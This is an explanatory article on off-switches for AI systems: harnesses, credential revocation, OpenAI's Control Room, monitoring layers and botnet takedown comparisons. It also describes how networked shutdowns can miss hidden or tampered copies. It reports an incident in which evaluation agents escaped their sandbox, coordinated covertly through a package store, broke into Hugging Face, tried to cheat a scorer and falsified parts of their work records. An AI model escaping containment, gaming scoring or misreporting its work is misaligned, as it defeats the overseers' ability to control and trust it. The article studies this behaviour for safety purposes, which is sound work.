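# Physical off-switches and shutdown mechanisms for AI systems that can conceal themselves on networks

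## What has to stop when a running AI is switched off?

An off-switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any mechanism that stops the system from running. Newspapers and legislators usually call it a "kill switch", but they use the phrase loosely. USA Today, for example, describes it as a catch-all for any software or hardware guardrail that could keep AI agents from taking unwanted actions.

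Operators ordinarily stop an AI by sending a command over a network to the computers that run it. This works if the operator knows which computers those are, the command reaches them, and their software carries it out. A rogue AI, meaning a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, might prevent any of these things from happening by copying itself elsewhere or hiding its activity. This possibility has led to interest in physical methods, such as cutting the power, unplugging machines, and building off-switches into chips. Some of these methods are in use today, some exist only as designs, and some are speculative.

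CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that in July 2026, agents in an internal security test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The parts of a running AI

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of AI scientists, distinguishes between AI models, systems and agents. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models plus other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An agent makes plans, works through multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

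A model is stored on disk as its weights, a file of numbers, often very large, that training has set. The file does nothing until a program called the inference engine loads it into the memory of accelerators, which are chips (such as data-centre GPUs) built for the calculations that AI models need. The engine then runs the model and returns its output. Another program, the harness, makes the model an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. Network connections join these parts, and all of them need electricity.

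The parts can be in different places and have different owners. A harness can run on someone's laptop while the inference engine runs in a cloud company's data centre and further copies of the weights are stored in other cities.

### One request, and where it could stop

Suppose a programmer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair a failing test. The harness builds a prompt containing the task and sends it to OpenAI's servers as an ordinary web request, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The inference engine there runs the prompt through the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is text naming an action for the harness to perform, such as opening a file. After a tool call, the harness performs the action, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the servers. Engineers call everything from the first prompt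 to the final answer a turn. A turn may contain dozens of these rounds (Vaughan 2026, *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*).

The model only produces text, and the harness acts on that text, for example by opening a file. The prompt also contains the record of the work so far, so it keeps growing. This matters for anyone trying to stop the agent, because the harness carries out its actions and holds much of its memory, while its reasoning happens in the data centre.

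An operator can intervene first at the harness. OpenAI's published Codex code includes a server that cancels a running turn on request, as the newsletter writer rickhigh notes. The next place is the credentials, the keys and passwords that let an agent into other systems. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks them and lets its operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft claims a halt order works even on an agent that tries to evade it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes that claim but reports no independent test of it.

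A network operator can block the address that sends requests to the model, or the model's provider can refuse them. The inference engine can also withhold its output, which is how OpenAI's Control Room halts research jobs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill-switches on the accelerator chips among possible controls at data centres, along with limits on the interconnect, the links over which chips exchange data. A related proposal is a chip that computes only while it holds a valid licence. An operator can also cut the electricity. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a shutdown at the scale of one building "could be trivially easy", down to literally pulling a plug.

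Each step along this path requires less cooperation from the agent's own software but generally disrupts more bystanders. Cancelling a turn stops one task, while cutting a building's power stops the work of every customer in it.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), complicate that picture in a useful way. They divide the technology into "intervention levels", from physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which an AI acts, and they point out that each level has both surgical and blunt options. At the network level, an operator can block one address for a while or break the connections among many. At the infrastructure level, the choice runs from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting an entire data centre. So a physical stop need not be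 a crude one, provided somebody knows which chip to disconnect. (CSET's levels are a rough map, as its authors admit, and do not line up exactly with the layers of real AI systems.)

Each level also has what CSET calls an intervention owner, the party with technical control over the switch. The owner may be neither the AI's developer nor the company that deployed it. Blocking an address, an account or a harness may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and so several owners acting together. Whoever gives the order has to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, whom to contact, and how to check that the measure worked. If the AI conceals itself, it is hard to trace the source and to confirm that the measure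 worked.

### Four outcomes that people call "shutdown"

Much of the confusion about kill switches comes from using one word for four results.

| Outcome | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Halting one job | One agent's or one experiment's use of the model | The model, which goes on serving everyone else |
| Halting every copy | All running instances of the model | The weights in storage |
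| Cutting the system off from others | Its traffic with the outside world | The computation itself, on the isolated machines |
| Erasing the weights | Any restart from the erased files | Any copy that the eraser did not find |

Even the narrowest of these can leave something running. CIOL reports that when Control Room halts a job, the research program behind it may continue without further output from the model.

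The nearest public example of the second outcome is a legal dispute, not an emergency. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This shows that a developer can withdraw a model from a very large public at short notice, but it shows less about stopping a rogue AI, because Anthropic ran the service and wanted to comply. Ending customers' access is also not quite the same as halting every running instance, since a company could close a model to the public and still run it internally.

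Once a model's weights have spread beyond the developer's control, every copy has to be found before the model can be shut down. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point makes the same point about AI in general in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. She says that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

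Disconnecting a system from the network is often the quickest way to limit harm, because the agent can no longer attack anyone else's computers. But disconnection does not stop the agent from computing. If the harness, the inference engine and the weights are all on the isolated machines, the agent can keep working on whatever it finds there, and it can resume contact if somebody restores the connection.

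### Why a halted model can come back

Starting a model means copying its weights from storage into the accelerators' memory. Cutting the power erases that memory and ends the calculation in progress, but it leaves the stored file intact. Ordinary use does not alter the file either, so the inference engine can load the same weights again and run the same model without retraining.

Anthropic's two models were available again within three weeks. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July, with a new filter for Fable 5 to block the technique that had prompted the order. The order had not required Anthropic to delete any weights.

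A restarted agent can sometimes resume its task. If the harness has saved a record of the work so far, it can send that record to the restarted model and continue from the last completed step. A permanent shutdown therefore has to deal with stored weights and saved records as well as running chips. Erasing the weights is the most thorough option, but only if every copy is erased, and an owner that has wiped all its own disks cannot be sure that nobody took a copy beforehand.

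### Replacing the model instead of restarting it

In an interview with USA Today, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares an AI agent to a stage play in which the models are the actors and the harness is the stage and the script. If a kill switch stops one model, the harness can send the same work to another, moving from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, then to a private cloud model and, if no American model is available, to a Chinese one. Nguyen says a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet, often on several computers at once. He concludes that the whole harness has to be shut down, and that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee this.

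The first half of this is well supported. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains that the Codex harness can work with models from different makers because it uses a shared format for its requests, and rickhigh describes a harness from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the model is just one more plug-in. But changing models takes preparation. Gartner, the consultancy, warns businesses that they cannot swap models seamlessly without a local program that intercepts requests and redirects them. The harness also needs working access to the second provider, and the second model may refuse the task or do it badly. Twenty or thirty lines of code is plausible for the bare loop, but not for a commercial product, which also has to manage long prompts.

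The conclusion about the internet is weaker. A harness does nothing without a model to call, so it would also stop if every available provider refused its calls, unless it had its own weights to run. If those weights were on the same machine, it would keep running even after the internet was shut down.

Nguyen also argues that a model without its harness has no personality and so cannot, by definition, be rogue. A bare model does take no actions, but the source of the bad behaviour still matters to whoever has to stop it. A new model may carry on with the old plan if the behaviour comes from the harness's instructions. If it comes from the weights, changing the model may end it, but putting a new harness around the old weights may bring it back. Responders who don't know the source would have to stop both the harness and the model.

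### Commands and physical changes

Cancelling a turn, revoking a password and refusing a request are all commands, and each needs a program at the other end to receive it and carry it out. Relying on that program is reasonable in a data centre that the operator controls, but less so elsewhere. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that shutting down a local device requires outside access to it and a user who has not altered it to ignore the order. The bills before the US Congress also mostly involve commands. DW explains that the AI Kill Switch Act would have a company disable or throttle technical processes rather than use a physical switch.

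The payload is what a shutdown delivers to a machine to stop the AI on it, such as a stop command or a clean-up program. A channel is out-of-band if it is separate from the one the AI system uses, such as a telephone call to a technician standing beside the server rather than a message over the network the agent is using. A mechanism fails closed if it stops the system when the mechanism itself breaks or loses contact. The opposite design keeps the system running, which suits a business that wants to avoid interruptions but is dangerous in an off-switch, because an AI could escape the switch by disabling it.

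The emergency stop on a factory machine needs no payload. In a common design, current flowing through the red button's closed contacts holds the machine's main power switch in place. Pressing the button breaks that circuit, a spring throws the power switch open, and the motor loses its supply. The machine's control program cannot prevent this. A severed wire in the circuit also stops the machine, rather than disabling the emergency stop.

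Chemical plants and refineries use a more elaborate mechanism called a safety instrumented system, which CSET takes as its model of an established shutdown technology. Sensors measure, say, the pressure in a vessel. A controller, separate from the one that runs the plant day to day, compares the reading with a limit. If the reading exceeds the limit, the controller releases a valve, and a spring closes the valve and shuts off the feed. The valve doesn't depend on the software that runs the plant. But the safety controller is often a computer itself, and someone who tampered with it could leave the valve open.

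Designs for AI hardware can also mix the two approaches. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a circuit that disables or slows a chip when it detects a 64-byte message with valid cryptographic proof of its origin. The message is a payload that has to arrive, but once it does, the circuit acts without going through the operating system or the model, and software has no interface for switching the circuit off. Forzani tested the circuit in hardware-description code for two GPU designs, but it has not been built.

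The industrial comparison has limits. A press or a reactor stands in one known place, but AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), run across data centres in many countries, with backup systems meant to preserve their work through a power failure. Stopping can also be dangerous in itself. In an example from Song and colleagues, an AI driving a car has to hand over to another system that can stop the car safely. They add that an AI system, unlike a chemical reactor, might take steps to prevent people from shutting it down.

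## How does a shutdown sent over a network work?

OpenAI runs one of the few network off-switches whose workings are public. *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026, describes a central service that tracks every job using a model on the company's research computers and can cut off any job's supply of model output. These jobs include training runs, evaluations and data processing. The service does not cover ChatGPT or the company's other products. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI serves customers from more centralised systems, where it already had tools for taking a model down.

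### From registration to refusal

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The researcher's program, which OpenAI calls the workload, first registers with Control Room and receives a job identifier. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), registration also links the job to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI requires a safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent.

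From then on the workload attaches its identifier to every request for model output. The inference engine that receives the request passes the identifier to Control Room and runs the model only if Control Room grants permission.

To stop the job, a person or an automated monitor sends the identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The engine then refuses the job's requests. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that a job may use several models on different engines and that an engine may serve several jobs. Blocking the identifier therefore stops the job on every engine at once without interrupting other people's jobs.

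OpenAI put the shutdown check in the programs that handle inference rather than in the research workloads themselves. Researchers write the workload code, change it often and run it in many different ways, so some of it is bound to be broken. The inference programs are far fewer and more uniform. All research inference has to pass through them, so the check still applies to a faulty experiment whose author forgot to include one.

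The drawback is that anything the workload has already started keeps running. A script that copies files, for instance, no longer needs the model and will run to the end unless somebody stops it separately.

Control Room also fails closed. If it crashes or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests "until Control Room resumes normal operation", OpenAI said, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. This makes it a dead man's switch, a mechanism that stops a machine unless permission to continue keeps arriving. An attacker who knocked the service offline would halt OpenAI's research but not free an agent. An ordinary software fault would also halt the research, which is a serious drawback for a company. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language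 report, says that OpenAI at first applied this mode only to research on frontier models, its most advanced, with the rest to follow within days.

### Why stopping can take 35 seconds

OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop instruction. It attributes the delay to a cache, a store of recent answers that a computer reuses instead of requesting them again.

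Research jobs send so many requests that a central service would struggle to check each one separately. A simple cache reduces the load by storing each permission for a short time. If a job sends 100 requests a second and a permission lasts 35 seconds, one check covers 3,500 requests. But a permission granted just before the stop instruction arrives stays valid until it expires, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds. Most stops should be quicker. If instructions arrive at random points in the life of a stored permission, the average delay would be about 17 seconds.

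How much an agent can do in that time depends on its speed and on how many copies are working. If a model produces 100 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), one stream of output can produce up to 3,500 more tokens in 35 seconds, and 1,000 streams can produce up to 3.5 million. If a tool call takes 100 tokens, the single stream can take up to 35 more actions. These speeds and sizes are round numbers for illustration, not OpenAI's. The real number of actions would probably be lower, because an agent usually has to wait for the result of one action before choosing the next.

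OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. One approach would be to send each stop directly to the engines instead of waiting for stored permissions to expire. Messages can get lost, though, and an engine that missed the stop would continue running, so expiring permissions would still be worth keeping as a backstop.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the 35-second figure. CIOL notes that the company has released no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

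### The slower part is deciding to stop

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives its instruction. Before that, a person or an automated system has to detect a problem and judge it serious enough to stop the job.

OpenAI relies mostly on other AI models to notice suspicious behavior by its agents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a four-layer monitoring system that uses little computing power at first and more on suspicious cases. First, simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and passes anything suspicious to an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

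Frontier training runs and OpenAI's internal use of Codex skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. A turn can be long, so an agent could do a lot before its first review. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

The Next Web (2026) reports that an alert pages researchers and security engineers. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because nobody has to prove that the agent is dangerous before stopping it. But 30 minutes is a long time for a fast agent, since the illustrative stream above could produce 180,000 tokens in that time.

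OpenAI estimated in August that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the inference it covers. At the time, the company required it whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, a more capable model, the company required it for any use with tools.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. It replayed the recorded activity through the monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the actual break-in came more than 30 hours after the point of that alert, so responders would have had over a day to act.

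The replay is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next incident. OpenAI ran the replay, and nobody has published an independent validation, according to *OpenAI*, a Diario TI article on the monitoring system. OpenAI had also expanded the monitors after the break-in, so it was testing them on a case it already understood well. The original failure happened partly because the company had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the evaluations where the trouble began.

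In a real incident in September, a model in a training run found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today's account ends with the team able to investigate while the run was still going. Diario TI adds that the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, that there was confusion about whether it should stop, and that somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

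That is five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows, and about 250 times Control Room's maximum delay of 35 seconds. Eliminating those 35 seconds would have made almost no difference. Letting the monitor send its own stop instruction to Control Room, which the new system permits, might have shortened the delay considerably. OpenAI's announcement says the company's monitor detected the September incident, but does not explicitly present Control Room as the remedy for the delay.

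Axios reports that OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". How well these procedures work will depend on how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it regularly stops harmless and expensive training runs, researchers will have a reason to want it weakened. Without published false-alarm figures, it is impossible to tell how close OpenAI is to having this problem.

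### Revoking credentials and ending processes

Control Room suits a company that runs its own inference engines. Many businesses that use agents rent the model and have no access to the engine, so they need to intervene elsewhere.

One option is to revoke the agent's credentials. For example, an agent that reads a company's sales records has to present a key or token (a digital pass, unlike the tokens of text above) to the sales database. Once the company cancels the pass, the database rejects the agent's requests. The model and harness can keep running, but neither can access the records. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works this way. MuleSoft's claim about evasive agents is plausible where the system receiving the request blocks it, because the agent doesn't have to cooperate.

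Revocation can have the same kind of delay as Control Room. Some systems check with the issuer each time somebody presents a pass, so cancellation takes effect almost immediately. Others accept any unexpired pass with a valid signature. This is faster and keeps working when the issuer is offline, but a pass that lasts an hour may remain usable for up to an hour after it is cancelled. Short-lived passes reduce the risk but must be renewed more often.

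A company can cancel only the credentials it controls. In the July incident, Diario TI reports, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's platform. Revoking every credential OpenAI had issued to the agents would not have affected those.

Another option is to end the agent's process, which is a running program that the computer's operating system manages. The operating system controls each process's access to the processor and memory. When an administrator terminates a process, the operating system removes that access, and an ordinary program cannot prevent this. Ending the harness process stops the agent from taking further actions through that harness, while ending the inference engine's process cuts off the model for everyone using that engine.

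The Indian Express lists CrowdStrike, a security company, among the firms that have developed AI kill switches. Its main product, Falcon, is a program that customers install on each of their computers. CrowdStrike advertises that security staff can use it from a central console to end a suspicious process or isolate the whole computer from the network. These claims are about software in general, and an AI agent can be harder to stop. It may have started other processes that keep running after the first one ends, and many servers automatically restart a program that has stopped, in case it crashed. A responder has to find the related processes and disable the automatic restart.

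Revoking an agent's credentials protects the systems that check them, wherever the agent is running, but the agent keeps running. Ending the process stops the agent on one machine, but any other copy can still use the credentials. In an emergency, a company would usually want to do both.

### Cutting the link to the model

A company that rents its model can also cut the connection between its agents and the infrastructure that runs the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, gave guidance on this in August 2026.

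When an agent's harness runs in an office and its model runs in a provider's data centre, every decision depends on the network link between them. The company can block the provider's addresses at its firewall, the device or program that controls traffic in and out of its network. The harness then receives no further decisions from the model. Control Room cuts the agent off at the model's end instead, by making the engine refuse its requests. Blocking the link has the advantage of requiring no help from the provider and no access to the agent's code.

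This kind of firewall rule is also less selective, because it cuts off every other program in the office that uses the same provider. It would not affect an agent whose model runs on the same machine, or one that could reach a model by a route the firewall does not cover.

### What these methods take for granted

All of these methods depend on a record of what is running. Control Room can refuse a job because the job has an identifier. If someone loaded a model onto research computers without connecting it to Control Room, there would be no identifier to block. OpenAI evidently considers this a real possibility, since it continuously searches for such models, using both ordinary programs and AI agents. Similarly, a company that has lost track of which credentials an agent holds may revoke some and miss others.

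The operator must also know where the system is and have some control there. Falcon can end a process only on a computer that has Falcon installed, and a firewall can block only traffic that passes through it. Control Room governs OpenAI's research engines, so a copy of the weights on an outsider's computer would run without its permission. Containment keeps an agent within reach of these controls, so OpenAI's 18 November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* names sandboxes as the safeguard for the research stage.

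Finally, the software that carries out the stop has to be intact. Failing closed helps when Control Room goes silent, but not if an intruder altered the service to keep granting permission, or altered an engine to stop checking for it. Output would continue and nothing would appear to be broken. Administrators can normally change or remove the software on the machines they manage, and the agents in the July incident eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An agent with that level of access might be able to reach the programs meant to stop it, but Control Room did not yet exist, so the incident does not show how well it would have resisted the agents.

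## Why can a network shutdown miss an AI that conceals itself?

A stop command sent over a network ends a copied AI only if four conditions hold for every copy: someone finds it, someone recognises it as the target, the command reaches its machine, and something on that machine carries out the command. Control Room can meet all four conditions for registered jobs on OpenAI's own research computers. On other people's machines, any of the four can fail, and concealment makes each failure more likely.

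### The four conditions

Defenders usually find a hidden program through traces such as odd network traffic, an unexplained cloud bill, or software that no administrator remembers installing. An AI copy that does little leaves few traces, and on a badly monitored computer nobody may notice even those. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out in the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detection now depends on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves. They add that open models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder to monitor.

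A responder may also inspect the right machine without recognizing the AI on it. Many businesses run inference engines for ordinary reasons, so finding one doesn't show which model it is running. Security tools often compare files with known malicious ones. Malware that keeps changing its own code can get past such tools at first, as Eurojust and Europol (2021), the EU agencies for judicial and police cooperation, explain in *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*. Further training similarly changes a weights file, so an altered copy would no longer match a fingerprint of the original. A responder who accepts looser matches to catch altered copies will end up stopping unrelated systems too.

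A command cannot reach a computer that is switched off, disconnected or behind a firewall that rejects it. National borders also limit a shutdown. An American court can authorise the FBI to send a command to computers in the United States, but for machines elsewhere the FBI usually needs another government's help, and that government may refuse.

Even if a shutdown command arrives, it depends on the software that receives it, which an AI with administrator rights might have replaced. Many businesses would struggle to stop even an AI agent that isn't hiding. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from a high figure, but it had forecast only 60%.

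### How many copies survive a good search?

Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies running, and a search has a 99% chance of finding each one. If responders stop every copy they find, 10 survive on average. The chance that the search finds all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If the ten survivors then copy themselves, and their copies do the same, there will be more than 1,000 again within seven doublings (10 × 2^7 = 1,280).

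To find every copy, the search would need far better than a 99% chance of finding each one. An even chance of finding them all requires about a 99.93% chance per copy. A 99% chance of finding them all requires about 99.999% per copy, or one miss in 100,000.

That calculation includes only the chance of failing to find a copy. If each of the four conditions independently holds 99% of the time, responders have about a 96% chance (0.99^4) of stopping a given copy, so about 39 of the 1,000 copies survive.

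These numbers are illustrations, and they depend heavily on the assumption that each copy is found or missed independently of the others. Real copies of one AI would probably share habits. Suppose all 1,000 hide in the same way, and a search has a 99% chance of exposing them all and a 1% chance of exposing none. The average number of survivors is still 10, but the chance of eliminating every copy rises from 0.004% to 99%. An AI whose copies all behave alike is therefore much easier to eliminate than one whose copies run on different kinds of machine and have different habits.

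The example also allows only one search. A second, independent search that was equally good would leave an average of 0.1 copies and a 90% chance of none. In practice, whatever hid ten copies from the first search may also hide them from the second, and the survivors can multiply in between. If each search removes 99% of the copies, the population shrinks over time as long as it doubles no more than six times between searches, or three times if each search removes 90%.

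Finally, the example assumes that survivors can copy themselves. Each new copy needs the weights, a powerful enough machine and a way to keep access to that machine, and these may be hard to get.

### What police have managed against botnets

The closest real test comes from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals or spies control remotely. Police have removed several, and the official accounts give fairly precise figures for the machines they reached but much less precise figures for those they missed.

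In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, spying software used by hackers working for the Chinese government, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI worked under nine successive warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. Most owners did not know their machines were infected. French police had already taken over the system the hackers used to send instructions to PlugX, according to Courthouse News, and the malware contained a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not affect anything else on the computer, then sent it.

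The Justice Department's announcement gives no figure for machines that stayed infected. According to an account quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, the FBI counted at least 45,000 American internet addresses that had exchanged data with the PlugX server since September 2023. The number of machines the operation cleaned is about 9% of that count, but the share left infected could be large or small, because a home computer's address can change many times in a year, an office full of computers can share one address, and some owners may have removed the malware themselves.

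The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes a 2021 operation against Emotet, a criminal botnet. Investigators gained access to its servers and identified the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021. Police in several countries replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which infected computers then downloaded as a routine update. The file cut each computer off from the criminals but did not remove other malware already installed through Emotet.

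Emotet was removed in April. Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) says it disappeared from "all infected devices", but nobody could have known that. The 1.6 million figure counts computers identified, not those cleaned, and a machine that had stopped checking for updates would never have received the file. The same caution applies to Qakbot, another criminal botnet. According to the Justice Department, in 2023 the FBI identified over 700,000 infected computers, took over the botnet's traffic and instructed the machines to download an uninstaller.

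In all three operations, the police avoided most of the searching because infected machines connected to a control server. Whoever held that server had a list of the machines and could send them commands, so capturing it largely met all four conditions at once.

Defenders could not do this with Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. It accepted only instructions carrying its makers' digital signature, so nobody else could order it to uninstall itself. The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, instead blocked the internet addresses where the worm looked for orders. In its own review, the group said it had kept the worm's author from gaining control of the network of infected machines, and counted this as a great success. However, an update still reached infected machines in April 2009 and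 installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. The group considered the clean-up its great failure because millions of machines remained infected.

A rogue AI that took its orders from a single server could be countered in the same way as PlugX, but copies that make their own decisions don't need such a server. They might also adapt to efforts to remove them, whereas Emotet's code depended on its human owners to respond. This is why some proposals for dealing with a worldwide outbreak are more drastic, such as shutting down the internet or sending another AI to hunt the copies. However, a frontier model is too large to run unnoticed on a home computer, as botnet malware can.

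### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on their developer's own computers, which should have made them easy to find. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat the scoring program. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

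OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a shared internal store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, dividing up work, assigning one another tasks and vetoing one another's plans. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's analysis suggests that most of these did so to learn how the scorer worked.

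OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The agents used passwords that Hugging Face's customers had accidentally made public, ran their own programs on the company's servers and gained administrator-level control over parts of its systems. Hugging Face locked them out on the 13th and disclosed the break-in on the 16th. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the 17th, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on the 19th led OpenAI's staff to the evaluation. On the 20th, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in.

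Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials after discovering that agents had gained administrator control of it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July with a fresh copy of the store, and by the following evening the agents had a new message board.

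So the first failure was that OpenAI's staff had the right evaluation in front of them on 27 June but did not recognize it as something to stop. OpenAI concedes that even after the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board's significance. In its July response, OpenAI dealt with the place where the agents had been talking but let the same model start again.

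TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, blames two other incidents of 2026 on poor configuration and monitoring, and argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented either. The Hugging Face case partly supports that view. OpenAI had the power to stop its own evaluation and did so on 5 July, for two days, but it didn't understand what it was stopping. The power still mattered once the company understood, because on 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all.

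The clean-up suggests how hard it is to shut everything down. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that carried their messages. By 23 July staff reported that every job using the main model's family had stopped. Six days later, on 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI had missed it even though it was searching its own computers for its own model and apparently nobody was trying to hide it.

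Stopping an agent also leaves behind whatever it has stored. On 19 July, agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access.

An incomplete stop can still do a lot of good. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects some outside process killed them. The attack lost much of its force almost immediately. The calculation about surviving copies doesn't account for this effect because it treats all copies as equally important.

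### Late discovery and deliberate concealment

Judging from the records, that week's delay came mostly from staff misjudging alerts they had received, rather than from the agents concealing themselves. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. A few did give hostile files and code changes bland, misleading labels. METR reached no conclusion about the delay because OpenAI's investigation was outside its remit.

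At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. All the false entries METR found were small and fairly obvious tests. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

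Those findings are very uncertain because METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that these assistants made errors and too readily adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that the assistants had lied. It also points out that a sufficiently successful forgery might leave no trace in the transcript.

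The agents' motive matters less than it might seem to someone trying to stop an AI remotely. A false log entry written to deceive a scorer would also deceive a monitor or an engineer who relied on the same log. Volume can also hide activity without any intent to conceal it. The part of the package store that served as the main message board held about 20 million entries, of which some 1.2 million were the agents' messages and pieces of their files. No human team could have read that in time to intervene.

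### Can an AI copy itself onto other machines?

According to OpenAI's account of the attack, the agents took passwords, code and data. The account doesn't mention any copying of the models' weights. The agents ran programs on other companies' machines, but the models directing them stayed on OpenAI's engines. Cutting off the output of those engines would therefore have stopped the agents from making any more decisions.

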